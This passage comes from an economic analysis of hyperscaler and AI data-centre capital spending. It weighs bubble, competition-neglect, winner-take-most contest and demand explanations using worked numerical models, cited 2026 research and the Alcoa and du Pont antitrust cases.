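Investors' hopes of reselling shares and their disagreements with one another affect share prices, but they affect the building of data centres only if managers respond to those prices. Extrapolation and easy credit can affect share prices too, but they can also affect building directly. Managers can extrapolate from last year's cloud sales when they decide how much to build, and companies can borrow to pay for data centres.

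### How high share prices become data centres

Economists often describe the link between share prices and capital spending with a ratio called Tobin's q, the market value of a company's capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If q is 1.5 and investors value a new data centre like the rest of the company, a site that costs $10 billion adds $15 billion to the company's market value, and shareholders gain $5 billion on paper as soon as the company builds it.

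High share prices also make capital cheap. A company that sells new shares for $10 billion, 30% above their fundamental value, gives up shares worth only $7.7 billion. In *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles*, companies use the proceeds of their first share sales to hire more researchers, and the knowledge those researchers produce remains useful after the crash. Cheap capital matters most for young companies that depend on investors' money. Hyperscalers have so far relied more on their own cash flow.

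Pressure is probably more important for managers at the hyperscalers. Wang and Chen describe the cloud companies' capital spending as partly defensive, because a company that holds back may lose business customers and AI developers to a rival. Its shareholders may punish it too, as in Doctorow's growth-story argument. Wang and Chen note that defensive spending still destroys value if the new capacity earns too little, but they don't measure how much of the spending is defensive.

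Companies also base their forecasts on one another's activity. Chipmakers plan output from hyperscalers' orders. Hyperscalers treat chip shortages and AI developers' contracts as signs of demand, and developers raise money by pointing to their own growth. Wang and Chen warn that during shortages customers may order twice what they need and cancel later. When all of these companies rely on the same orders, their mistakes run in the same direction and add up.

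*Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero 2026) models an economy in which AI equipment does work that people used to do, which shifts income to the owners of capital. The owners save more as they grow richer, and their saving lowers interest rates, so the economy can support a larger stock of equipment. This gives the economy two stable states, one with little AI capital and one with a lot. If investors price everything correctly, an economy that starts in the low state stays there. Excessive optimism raises q, the market value of capital relative to its replacement cost, and speeds up investment. If prices fall back after the economy has passed a threshold, the equipment stays and workers earn higher wages. If they fall back sooner, the economy returns to the low state. In both cases, the investors who financed the boom lose money when prices fall.

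In the January version of the paper, Caballero called such booms "rational but fragile", but in the June version they depend on mistaken optimism. Economists can therefore model similar booms with or without investor error. Caballero's numbers are illustrative, so they can't be used to estimate how much AI capital would be enough. Short-lived chips make the threshold harder to reach, because part of each year's spending goes to replacing old ones.

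### Competition neglect

Builders can overspend even if they forecast demand perfectly. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2013) separates two errors that look alike from outside. A firm may overestimate how long a jump in demand will last, or it may judge demand correctly but fail to allow for the capacity its rivals will add in response, which is known as competition neglect.

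Suppose the price of a unit of compute is 100 minus total capacity. Capacity is now 20, so the price is 80, and a new unit costs 40 over its lifetime. Four firms each plan to add 15 units. Each counts only its own addition, which would bring capacity to 35 and the price to 65, so each expects a profit of 25 a unit. Together they add 60 units, which raises capacity to 80 and lowers the price to 20. Every new unit then loses 20, so each firm loses 300 instead of making the 375 it expected.

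| How much of its rivals' building each firm counts | Price it expects | Profit it expects per unit | Actual profit per unit if all four build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65 | 25 | −20 |
| Half | 42.5 | 2.5 | −20 |
| All | 20 | −20 | −20 |

A firm doesn't have to ignore its rivals' building completely to go ahead with its own. It would still build if it allowed for half of theirs, which is roughly the share Greenwood and Hanson estimate that shipowners allow for. It would stop only if it allowed for more than about 56%. If all four firms had forecast correctly, each could have added 10 units and broken even.

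Overestimating demand would have produced the same losses. Suppose each firm counts all 60 new units but thinks customers will soon pay 20 more for any given capacity. It then expects a price of 40 and builds because it thinks it will break even. If demand doesn't grow, the price is again 20. An outsider who sees only the capacity and the price can't tell which mistake the firms made. The firms' internal forecasts would show which it was, if they had separate figures for the industry's capacity and its sales.

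Once the firms have built 80 units, they will keep running them at a price of 20 if running a unit costs only 10. The low price lasts until equipment wears out or demand catches up. Customers would buy 60 units at a price of 40, so demand has to grow by a third before they buy all 80 at that price. If demand grows that fast every year, the firms would need to stop building for only one year. But all of them would have to stop, and a firm that ignores its rivals has little reason to.

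Customers benefit, since they pay 20 for something that costs 40. An indispensable service can still earn its owners very little, as airlines show. Ma (2026), in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, reports a sceptic's warning that the data-centre business may end up with small margins, intense competition and high expenses.

People seem to overlook their rivals when they decide whether to enter a market. *What Competition?* examined company founders, professionals who had considered founding a company and participants in an experiment. All three groups focused mainly on their own competence and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition. In an experiment by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, summarised by the Innovation Growth Lab, participants decided whether to enter a market in which their rank affected their pay. Entrants together earned an average of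 $16.87 a round when ranks were set by chance, but when ranks depended on skill, more people entered and together they lost an average of $1.56. Researchers who later repeated the experiment with both men and women in every session could not reproduce the main result, so the experiment is weak evidence of a general human tendency.

Hyperscalers also have better information than those participants, because four companies announce their budgets every quarter and any of them can add up the others' plans. But Greenwood and Hanson note that competition neglect can be especially strong when firms learn the consequences of their decisions late, and building delays mean that a company ordering a data centre today won't see the resulting price for a year or more. A planner who knows the rivals' budgets exactly may also still assume that the rivals' sites will be the empty ones. Adding up the budgets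 would not correct that overconfidence about winning customers.

### Booms and crashes without a mistake

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains how share prices can rise and fall as if in a bubble even though investors make no avoidable errors. In the model, a new technology appears, and nobody knows how productive it is. A few small companies try it, and investors learn from the results. The rest of the economy adopts it only if the expected gain justifies the cost and the risk.

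While the technology is confined to small companies, its failure would hurt few people, and investors can spread that risk by holding many other shares, so they accept a fairly low return. As adoption becomes likely, the technology starts to affect everybody's wealth. Investors can no longer avoid the risk by holding other shares, so they demand a higher return, which lowers the price of any given future payment.

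An invented example shows how the two forces combine. Investors expect a share to make a single payment of $100 in ten years. At a required return of 8%, it is worth $46 today. Good results soon raise the expected payment to $150, and the price jumps to $69. Then the whole economy begins to adopt the technology. The expected payment rises again, to $160, but investors now require a 14% return, and the price drops to $43. The share has lost almost 40% of its peak value, even though the technology succeeded and the expected payment rose both times.

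The pattern looks more foolish in hindsight than it was, because historians study the technologies that changed the economy, while investors held shares in many that might have done so. In the model, investors earn a fair return across all of these technologies. They never expect prices to fall, and no one could have made easy money by betting on the crash. This is the main difference from a bubble caused by extrapolation, which is predictably followed by low returns.

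Pástor and Veronesi find the pattern in American railway shares before the Civil War and in internet shares. Between 1997 and 2002, the volatility of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index tripled, and its beta, a measure of how strongly its shares move with the whole market, doubled. Both peaked in 2002, when prices were lowest, and productivity growth then accelerated. The fit is good, but there are only two episodes, and volatility would also rise if an ordinary bubble burst.

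Pástor and Veronesi's model suits AI shares better than AI construction. It assumes that the companies trying out the technology are tiny compared with the economy, and that large investment comes only after investors have learned enough about it. AI is well past that early stage. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put forecast 2026 capex by the four hyperscalers and Oracle at 2.4% of American GDP, up from 0.6% in 2022. In the model, spending on that scale means that large-scale adoption has begun. The model could then explain a fall in AI shares, but not data centres that stand empty.

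### Working backwards from the spending

Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI must be if the companies investing in it know what they are doing, rather than the usual question of whether it is productive enough to justify the spending.

Wachter and Wachter's five companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and about as much in 2023. Their investment rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $755 billion for 2026 and an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. The total for 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and that the 2022 investment only replaced worn-out equipment, so the companies started with $620 billion of capital.

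They then assume that the last dollar invested just breaks even, earning the return investors require and nothing more. In their model, the amount of capital that meets this condition rises in proportion to productivity. The companies' desired capital therefore reveals the productivity they believe in:

rise in productivity = (total investment ÷ initial capital + 1 − δ) ÷ (1 + 3δ)

Here δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With the figures above, the result is (3.95 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75, or about 2.7. The managers are behaving as if productivity in the AI sector had risen to 2.7 times its previous level. In the model, the sector's yearly output would have to grow from about $870 billion to $2.34 trillion by the end of 2027.

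The figure is less precise than it looks. No company has given guidance for 2027, which accounts for over 40% of the total. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, the same formula would give 2.4. If equipment lasted six years, as Alphabet assumes for its servers, the result would be 2.3. Either would still be a remarkable increase in a few years.

A larger problem is that the break-even assumption rules out the bubble explanation from the start. In the competition-neglect example, an economist using this method would see that the four firms have a total capacity of 80, assume that the last unit covers its cost of 40, and conclude that customers will buy 80 units at that price. Customers will buy only 60, so the economist would mistake the firms' overestimate for actual demand. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their figure measures the gain managers believe in, and that the investments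 lose money if that belief is wrong.

Strategic motives also distort the figure, even if nobody makes a forecasting error. If a fifth of the $2,452 billion went on keeping rivals out or racing for a dominant position, the remaining spending would imply a rise of only 2.2. But a firm that already has market power may build less than it would under competition, to keep prices high, and the true gain would then be larger than the spending implies.

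Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied gain ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, which started from a very small base, with Microsoft at 3.6. They take this as evidence that the implied gain is high even without assumptions about the group. But these results don't rule out a strategic motive, because a company that builds to shut out a rival will also have a high figure. The threefold difference between companies that buy similar equipment suggests that the calculation reflects their ambitions as well as the technology's productivity.

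### Why no single test can settle it

An analyst needs an estimate of the right price to call a price too high. Suppose the share that pays $5 next year, when investors require a 10% return, sells for $130. If the payments grow by 5% a year forever, the share is worth $100 and is overpriced. At 6% growth it is worth $125, and at 7% it is worth $167, which would make it a bargain at $130. Whether the share is in a bubble or a bargain can therefore depend on a difference of two percentage points in future growth, which no one can observe.

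Every test for a bubble is therefore also a test of a model of value. If the test fails, either the market or the model may be wrong. Wang and Chen take this point from the economist Eugene Fama and acknowledge that they can't avoid the problem. Statistical tests that use only prices have it too. Some detect periods of accelerating price growth, which a rational bubble would produce, but a company with accelerating profits would show the same pattern in its price.

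It is somewhat easier to judge whether investors expect too much from physical investment. Wang and Chen propose that a year's AI revenue should at least cover the cost of the equipment spread over its useful life, the running costs and the required return on the capital. For $100 billion of equipment that lasts six years, costs $10 billion a year to run and must return 10%, the revenue needed is about $37 billion. If the equipment lasts only four years, it is $45 billion. This calculation also depends on assumptions, but within a few years owners will be able to check them against how long their chips earned money and at what price.

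Wang and Chen argue that analysts should apply such tests to each layer of the industry separately. Chipmakers now have large profits, but from a few customers who may be ordering too much. Cloud companies have loyal business customers but may earn little on their newest capacity. Investors in data centres sometimes commit money for longer than the chips inside will be useful. AI developers are growing fast but have large computing bills. Many makers of AI applications sell products that rivals can easily copy. Wang and Chen propose measuring each layer's exposure to AI, its fundamental value, its price movements, the hype around it and the payback on its capital spending, and then grading it from a sound "buildout" to a "fragile bubble".

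The paper sets out hypotheses, data sources and a statistical design for these tests, but leaves others to carry them out. Its conclusion that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics" is a judgement based on earlier research and company figures. The judgement is reasonable, but it doesn't establish which layers are in trouble or how badly.

Dividing the industry into layers also has a limit, because one layer's spending is another's revenue. A chipmaker can pass every test of current profit while its customers build capacity they will never fill. Wang and Chen recognise this danger and hypothesise that risk rises when companies justify capex by demand from firms whose own revenue depends on more AI capex. Tests of a chipmaker would therefore have to trace its sales to the people and businesses that pay to use AI.

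## Models of a race for a few dominant positions, and the predictions that separate the explanations

Companies racing for the same prize can waste a great deal of money even if they all forecast correctly and none is trying to frighten off newcomers. Economists call this a contest, in which rivals compete for a few prizes by spending resources they cannot recover. In AI, the prize would be a dominant position in compute, worth whatever profit the holder earns beyond an ordinary return on its capital.

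### The standard contest

In the simplest version, often named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the firm spends x, all the firms together spend X, and the prize is worth V, then

expected gain = V × (x ÷ X) − x

An extra dollar raises the firm's chance of winning by (X − x) ÷ X². The firm keeps spending until that increase is worth exactly a dollar, so V × (X − x) ÷ X² = 1. When n identical firms all do this, X is n times x, and each of them spends

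x = V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

With a prize of 1,000 and four firms, each firm spends 187.5, for a total of 750. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, which is worth 250, so it expects to gain 62.5 after its spending. No firm has made a mistake, yet together they spend three quarters of the prize's value, and three of the four lose everything they spent.

The firms would do better if they all agreed to spend a tenth as much, because each would still win a quarter of the time and expect to gain 231. But if three of them kept to the agreement, the fourth could spend 181, win about three times in four and expect to gain 582. Without a way to enforce the agreement, each goes back to spending 187.5.

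If all four firms believe the prize is worth 1,500 when it is really worth 1,000, each spends 281.25 and expects to gain 93.75. Their total spending is 1,125, more than the prize, and each firm loses 31.25 on average. Rivalry for market power accounts for 750 of that spending, and the mistaken forecast adds 375. With four firms, an overestimate of more than a third turns the average gain into a loss. With ten, the threshold falls to about 11%, because the race leaves so little profit to offset a mistake.

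Unlike the spending in this example, data centres also produce something that customers buy. Suppose firms recover 60 cents of each dollar from ordinary sales of compute, whoever wins. Only 40 cents is then at risk, so the firms keep building until they have spent 1,875, which puts 750 at risk. They recover the other 1,125 from customers. Without the prize they would have built nothing, because they would lose 40 cents on every dollar. Large sales to real customers are therefore compatible with a race for market power.

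Firms may also value the same prize differently. *The AI investment race*, a paper discussed below, cites Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's 1982 argument that a monopolist can have more to lose from a newcomer's success than the newcomer has to gain. In a two-firm contest where winning is worth 1,500 to an established firm and 1,000 to a newcomer, the established firm spends 360 and the newcomer 240. A company with a very profitable search or advertising business might therefore outspend its rivals in AI, even if it expected only modest new sales.

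### When there is more than one winner

Few people expect a single company to control compute, so a race with several winners is more realistic. Derek Clark and Christian Riis studied such contests in 1996. Suppose the first winner emerges as before, the second emerges the same way from the remaining firms, and so on, and the winners split the 1,000 equally.

| Winners among four firms | Prize for each winner | Each firm spends | Total spending | Each firm expects to gain | If its three rivals each spend 10% more, the firm spends |
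| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 187.5 | 750 | 62.5 | 168 |
| 2 | 500 | 146 | 583 | 104 | 143 |
| 3 | 333 | 90 | 361 | 160 | 93 |

Firms spend less when the race has more winning positions, because a firm that misses first place still has a chance at the others. The number of positions also changes how a firm responds to its rivals. In a race for a single prize, a firm that is already unlikely to win cuts back when its rivals spend more, because each dollar it spends now adds less to its chance of winning. When three of the four firms will win, a firm spends slightly more in response to its rivals, because the main danger is being the one left out.

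The common explanation for the hyperscalers' budgets, that each company has to match the others, holds in this model only if the companies are trying not to come last. In a race for a single top position, evenly matched rivals would lower their budgets when one company raised its own.

### An estimate of how much the race wastes

Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) models the AI build-out as a contest in *The AI investment race*, published in July by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. Firms in the model compete over time for a few dominant positions. They can finance the race with debt and circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that uses the money to buy from it. Both forms of financing let a firm commit money early to gain a head start, but they also make a bust more likely.

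Debt makes a bust worse because AI hardware is specialised. For example, a company might own chips that cost 100 and owe 60 on them. If only that company is in trouble, it might sell the chips for 80 and repay its lenders. But if the whole industry is in trouble, the obvious buyers are trying to sell too, so the chips may fetch only 50 and the lenders lose 10. The lower price also reduces the value of other companies' chips as collateral for their loans. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that losses from such fire sales grow with debt, and that one firm's failure can spread to others through their financial ties, especially when those ties are concentrated in a few firms.

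Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's numbers using company accounts and disclosed deals. Under what the paper calls a conservative baseline, firms invest around 1.5 times the socially efficient amount, so a third of the investment is excess. Where demand is less elastic, meaning lower prices attract few extra purchases, firms invest around three times the efficient amount, and two thirds is excess. The increase makes sense because extra capacity is then worth little to customers but still takes business from rivals. Applied to the hyperscalers' combined guidance of $720–740 billion for 2026, these shares would imply very roughly $240 billion or $490 billion of excess investment.

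*The AI investment race* assumes a winner-take-most market and calculates how much firms would overinvest in it, so its estimates depend on that assumption. Fitting the model to accounts and deals makes the calculation more realistic but doesn't test the assumption. Accounts record how much a company spent and borrowed, and those figures could look the same if it were building to serve customers in a market with no dominant position to win. A test would have to compare this model with one that has no such position and find data that fit one better than the other.

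The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, published in June, draws on the same model but is more cautious about the premise. It says the race "may be partly driven by the perception" that only a few players will dominate. The report estimates the sector's net surplus (revenue minus capex and debt service) for different amounts of AI capex committed between 2025 and 2030, from about $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion. The surplus shrinks as competition drives capex up, and it could become negative if AI disappoints, a scenario in which productivity is 50% lower and part of the financing unwinds. The BIS chose those figures to show what a bad outcome might cost, not how likely it is.

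Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, notes that the BIS stops short of calling the boom a bubble. That is the right way to read the model under the definitions used here, because firms in a contest can invest far more than is best for society while each correctly expects to make money.

Economists disagree about whether races always lead to too much investment. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that developers invest too little in new AI models. Taking customers from rivals profits a developer without benefiting society, which encourages too much investment. But users also get more from a new model than they pay for, and the developer has no reason to count that benefit, which leads to too little. The paper puts the business taken from rivals at three quarters of the benefit that users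 don't pay for.

That result depends on a particular formula for demand and on holding the firms' strategies fixed. It also covers only AI models, while the hyperscalers spend most of their money on hardware and buildings. Still, it shows how much the 1.5 depends on assumptions about customers.

### The prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) makes a simpler argument, treating the decision to invest as a yes-or-no choice in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The first number in each cell is the firm's payoff and the second is its rival's.

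| | Rival invests heavily | Rival does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm invests heavily** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **Firm does not** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If the rival invests, the firm gets 2 by investing and 1 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the firm gets 4 by investing and 3 by holding back. Both firms therefore invest and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Goswami uses this to explain how an executive can say that the industry is overheating and keep spending. The explanation doesn't assume that managers are irrational, so what Goswami calls a "productive bubble" need not involve mistaken expectations.

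The conclusion depends on the payoffs, which Goswami chose to reflect a judgement that falling behind is "existential" while overspending only costs money. The payoffs also make investing worth exactly one point more than not investing, whatever the rival does. A firm with these payoffs would spend just as much if its rival stopped, so the table can't explain why one company would increase its budget in response to another's.

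Goswami points out two weaknesses. The table leaves out some ways the players' choices affect each other, because a rival that gets ahead also makes talent and supplies harder to obtain. Investing heavily also becomes less attractive if additional spending brings smaller gains in capability.

A larger problem is that the firm could also rent capacity, or wait and build later with better chips. If renting were worth 2.5 against a rival that invests heavily, the firm would rent, and the dilemma would disappear. Many companies do rent, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which rents part of its compute.

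Waiting may also be less dangerous than the payoffs suggest, because a leader's advantage wears off quickly. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, report that Elon Musk's company xAI had one of the three highest-ranked language models within 17 months of its founding. Goswami writes that models anyone can download have consistently come within about six months of the leaders. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, a version of a model loses value at 3.2 log points a year, which leaves about 4% of its value after twelve months.

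But there may be no compute to rent during a shortage, and a site with a grid connection may be gone by next year. A company's cloud provider may also be its competitor. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position against OpenAI once Microsoft had competing models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are in the business of selling compute, so renting it from others is not much of an alternative for them. The dilemma therefore describes these three companies better than it describes Meta or an AI developer.

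*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, with a risk of catastrophe. In the model, firms race when the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A plausible reason is that a firm that drops out is still exposed to the danger if a rival succeeds. Evidence that a company expected to lose money would therefore not prove that it had made a forecasting error.

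### Does AI have only a few winners?

All these models assume the prize exists. Korinek and Vipra examine whether it does for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Training a leading model is expensive but serving one more customer is cheap, so a developer with many customers has lower costs per customer. The same model can also write code and give health advice, which favours a few general suppliers over many specialised ones.

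Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on the compute for leading AI systems had roughly tripled every year. Suppose a leading model costs $1 billion to develop and customers pay enough to cover $10 billion of development costs a year. The market has room for ten developers. If the cost of a model triples each year while the total that customers cover only doubles, there is room for six developers after one year, four after two and two after three. If both triple, there is still room for ten. Korinek and Vipra think it unclear whether the cost or the total that customers cover will grow faster.

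They compare this with the rise of online platforms, where many firms entered and lost money for years before all but one or a few left the market. Network effects helped the survivors, because a social network becomes more useful as more people join. Network effects matter much less for AI models, since one person's use of ChatGPT hardly benefits another. User data improve models but are not the main source of progress. Customer inertia protects leaders in both industries.

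Unlike a platform company, a developer with the best AI model can also use it to build the next one faster, so a small lead might grow until no rival can catch up. If that happened, the prize would be very large and perhaps only one developer would win it.

So far, leads have been short. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and people comparing answers preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time. Observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. *The Warring States Period*, a forum post from 2026, still describes an oligopoly in which leadership changes hands, and predicts that developers will protect themselves with distribution, low costs and close ties to customers.

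If models become interchangeable, the advantage may shift to whoever owns the hardware. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that it will go to the companies that can finance, build and run infrastructure most cheaply. Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) compares the industry to cloud computing, where several companies can succeed, but only if they can sustain huge investments. Hyperscalers would then have reason to race, and more than one could win. But low costs bring a company only an ordinary reward for efficiency unless they also allow it to keep prices well above those costs.

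The hyperscalers' suppliers may also take much of the profit. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that AI developers will continue to compete intensely while a few companies control the hardware they all need. It cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis on N3, an advanced manufacturing process at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. AI chips accounted for 9% of N3 output in 2025, and SemiAnalysis projected 60% for 2026 and 90% for 2027. A cloud company that outspends all its rivals could still have to pay whatever prices TSMC and the chip designers set.

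The premise of a few dominant positions is therefore more convincing for chipmaking and large-scale cloud computing than for AI models. That matters for the BIS estimate, because a prize that lasts six months would justify far less spending than one that lasts twenty years.

### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what one would expect to observe if a single explanation accounted for most of the spending.

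| Observation | Compute-monopoly explanation | Bubble explanation | Demand explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rival orders more capacity while the firm's own demand stays the same | The firm orders more if the rival threatens its position or wants the same scarce inputs; otherwise it may cut back | The firm orders more because it takes the order as a sign of demand, or it ignores the order | The firm orders the same amount or less, because extra supply lowers prices |
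| Early prices and later margins | Low prices for customers who will find it hard to leave, then margins that stay high | Prices that fall below full cost once the new capacity opens | High prices during a shortage, then margins that give an ordinary return on capital |
| Investment by firms without cloud customers | Small, unless they have another dominant position to win or defend | Large, even if they have little use for the capacity | In line with what compute adds to sales of their own products |
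| Funding of weak entrants | Scarce, because the incumbents' capacity deters investors | Plentiful and on easy terms | Limited to entrants with firm orders or low costs |
| Share prices when a firm announces more spending | Its own hold steady or rise, and those of the firms it may shut out fall | Its own and its rivals' rise together, then fall back | Its own and its rivals' rise if the news is about demand, and the gains last |
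| Spending after share prices fall | Continues while the firm has cash, perhaps faster as weak rivals drop out | Falls quickly at many firms | Follows customers' orders |
| Full data centres (separates nothing) | Expected | Expected until capacity outruns demand | Expected |
| High and rising spending (separates nothing) | Expected | Expected | Expected |

High spending fits all three explanations because each was designed to account for it. Even if the demand explanation is correct, high spending is weak evidence of how large the demand will be. Wachter and Wachter infer managers' beliefs from their investment and find that it implies between 5 and 58 percentage points of additional cumulative GDP growth by 2030, depending on the assumptions.

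A firm's response to a rival's orders may be the most informative evidence, but it is hard to separate from changes in the firm's own demand. Two cloud companies may both order more in the same month because they have heard from the same customers. A better test would use a rival's order that has a local cause, such as winning a site after a state changes its tax rules. Even then, the firm might be responding to fear of a shortage rather than seeking market power. The BIS warns that bottlenecks in electricity and chips can lead firms to secure future capacity with long contracts. A firm that fears a shortage might order earlier, but its later orders should then be smaller, whereas a firm trying to protect its position would order more in total.

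A company that orders more because it is bidding for control should react most to orders from rivals that want its customers or sites. If it instead treats any large order as good news about AI, it should react just as much to an order from a company in another market.

A cloud company that charges an AI developer less than cost may be trying to lock the developer in, or it may have built too much capacity. It may take years to tell which, because the two explanations predict different outcomes only after the contract ends. Wang and Chen suggest asking whether capital spending creates additional cash flow or merely preserves a company's competitive position. Spending in a race would often only preserve a company's position, because much of it offsets what rivals spend, but the eventual winner's margins should then rise and stay high. Margins could also rise for a while because a shortage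 lasts longer than expected, so high margins would be stronger evidence of a successful race at a time when anyone can buy chips and electricity.

Meta invests in computing power without having cloud customers, which counts against the narrow form of the compute-monopoly explanation, in which companies invest to control those who rent compute from them. Meta may instead be racing for a place among the leading AI developers, or defending its advertising business as the monopolist in Gilbert and Newbery's model would. Its lack of cloud customers therefore doesn't establish that it is serving demand or caught in a bubble.

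Funding for weak entrants is better evidence of what their investors believe than of what hyperscalers believe. In the four-firm contest, a newcomer's first dollar buys a chance worth $1.33 (the prize of 1,000 divided by total spending of 750). If the newcomer's money is only half as effective as the other firms', the chance is worth 67 cents and the newcomer stays out. It would still stay out if everyone believed the prize was 1,500, because total spending would rise to 1,125 and the ratio would be unchanged. Weak firms get funding only when their backers are more optimistic than the leading firms or overrate the newcomer. Cheap loans to many badly placed neoclouds would therefore be evidence of a bubble among their lenders, but not among hyperscalers such as Microsoft.

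The contest model gives a more precise prediction for share prices than the table does. If one of the four firms unexpectedly commits another 10, its own expected gain hardly changes, from 62.5 to 62.4, because it was already spending the amount that maximized that gain. Each rival's expected gain falls from 62.5 to 59.2. The announcement should therefore lower the rivals' share prices and barely move the investor's own. Ordinary competition can also lower rivals' shares, however, because one firm's new capacity reduces the price that every firm can charge. Entry deterrence predicts that the other incumbents' shares will rise along with the investor's, while those of newcomers such as CoreWeave fall.

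When share prices fall because customers have cancelled orders, all three explanations predict less building, so the fall can't distinguish between them. A fall caused by higher interest rates is a better test, though higher rates also make any long-lived investment less attractive. The comparison works best for companies with plenty of cash, because a company that depends on lenders may have to stop building whatever its motive.

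### How far one observation should move a belief

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one claim over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first claim is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A company can seek market power and also expect too much from it, so the ratio should compare the claim that the company seeks market power with the claim that it doesn't. Whether its forecasts are too high needs a separate calculation.

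Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that gaining market power is a major reason for a company's spending. A rival then wins a nearby site, and the company orders more capacity even though the company's own bookings have not changed. The analyst judges that the chance of this happening is 60% if the company sought market power and 20% if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 3 and the probability to 50%.

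Those percentages are invented, and the second matters as much as the first. If fear of a shortage would lead half of all companies with no interest in market power to do the same, the ratio is only 1.2 and the probability rises from 25% to 29%. Full data centres might be 90% likely whether or not companies seek market power, which gives a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 25%.

The analyst also can't multiply by 3 every time the company places such an order. Ten orders in one quarter may all follow from a single decision by its board, in which case the last nine add almost no evidence. Orders by different companies, in different years and for different inputs, would add much more.

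## What earlier industries show

The AI boom is still under way, so nobody knows yet what the data centres will earn or who will own them in twenty years. The outcomes of older booms are known. Lawsuits have also exposed the internal plans of a few companies that built ahead of their rivals, and those plans are better evidence of motive than what executives tell investors.

### Two companies accused of building to exclude

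Patents protected the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) until 1909, and nobody else produced new aluminium in the United States for the next three decades. Alcoa's annual output grew from less than 42 million pounds at two plants in 1912 to about 327 million pounds at five plants in 1934. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, a federal appeals court ruled that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the market. Hand (1945), writing for the court, was willing to assume that the company had done nothing morally wrong since 1912. But he objected to its "doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field", and could think of no more effective way to exclude a competitor.

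Hand inferred Alcoa's purpose from the outcome, which is weak evidence. A company that expected demand to grow eightfold would have built the same five plants even if it had never considered its rivals. Alcoa's profits aren't clear evidence of its purpose either. They averaged about 10% a year on its capital, and Hand thought the threat of imports probably kept its prices down. He considered the level of profit irrelevant because he read the law as forbidding a company to monopolise a market whether or not customers overpay.

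Alcoa's market share was 33%, 64% or over 90%, depending on whether one counts recycled metal and the metal that Alcoa turned into products itself. Judge Learned Hand left out recycled metal because Alcoa had controlled the supply of that metal when it was new. He counted the metal Alcoa used itself because those products reduced other manufacturers' need for metal. Anyone who measures concentration in computing power has to make a similar choice, because Google and Meta use many of their chips for their own products, and shares of the cloud rental market don't include those chips.

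Alcoa lost its dominance before any court broke it up. During the Second World War, the federal government built aluminium plants, and it passed many of them to two newcomers, Reynolds and Kaiser. Alcoa had been building ahead of demand for thirty years, but that did not protect it from rivals whose plants the government had paid for. When the case reached the remedy stage after the war, Alcoa held less than half of the industry, according to *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, Whittemore's summary of the later ruling.

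In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, dismissed a similar charge against the chemical company du Pont over titanium dioxide, the pigment that makes paint and paper white. The FTC printed its reasons, with long extracts from du Pont's files, in the same volume as its *In the Matter of Atlantic Richfield Company* (1980).

Since 1952 du Pont had been able to make the pigment from ilmenite, a cheap, low-grade ore. Its rivals used either a purer ore called rutile or an older acid process that left three and a half tons of waste for every ton of pigment. For years du Pont's process gave it no great advantage. But around 1970 rutile became scarce and new environmental rules made the waste expensive to dispose of, which left du Pont with much lower costs than its rivals.

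In May 1972 Du Pont's pigments department proposed to capture most of the market's growth, raising the company's share from about 31% to 56% by 1980 and perhaps to 65% by 1985. Du Pont would enlarge two plants and build a third, which it later sited at De Lisle, Mississippi. It also refused to license its process. Looking back in 1975, planners wrote that the pricing policy would pay for Du Pont's own expansion "but limit competition's ability to expand".

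That year a recession forced du Pont to reconsider the new plant, and the planners compared building it with waiting or merely holding the company's market share. They worked out what price would prompt rivals to expand and what price would ruin any firm. De Lisle had to run near capacity within three or four years to be worth building. If du Pont waited, they warned, rivals would expand and a plant of that size would take about ten years to fill. By their reasoning, the plant's return depended on what rivals did. Their warning was also more about when to invest than how much, as in the model by Huberts and colleagues, where the incumbent deters entry by investing early.

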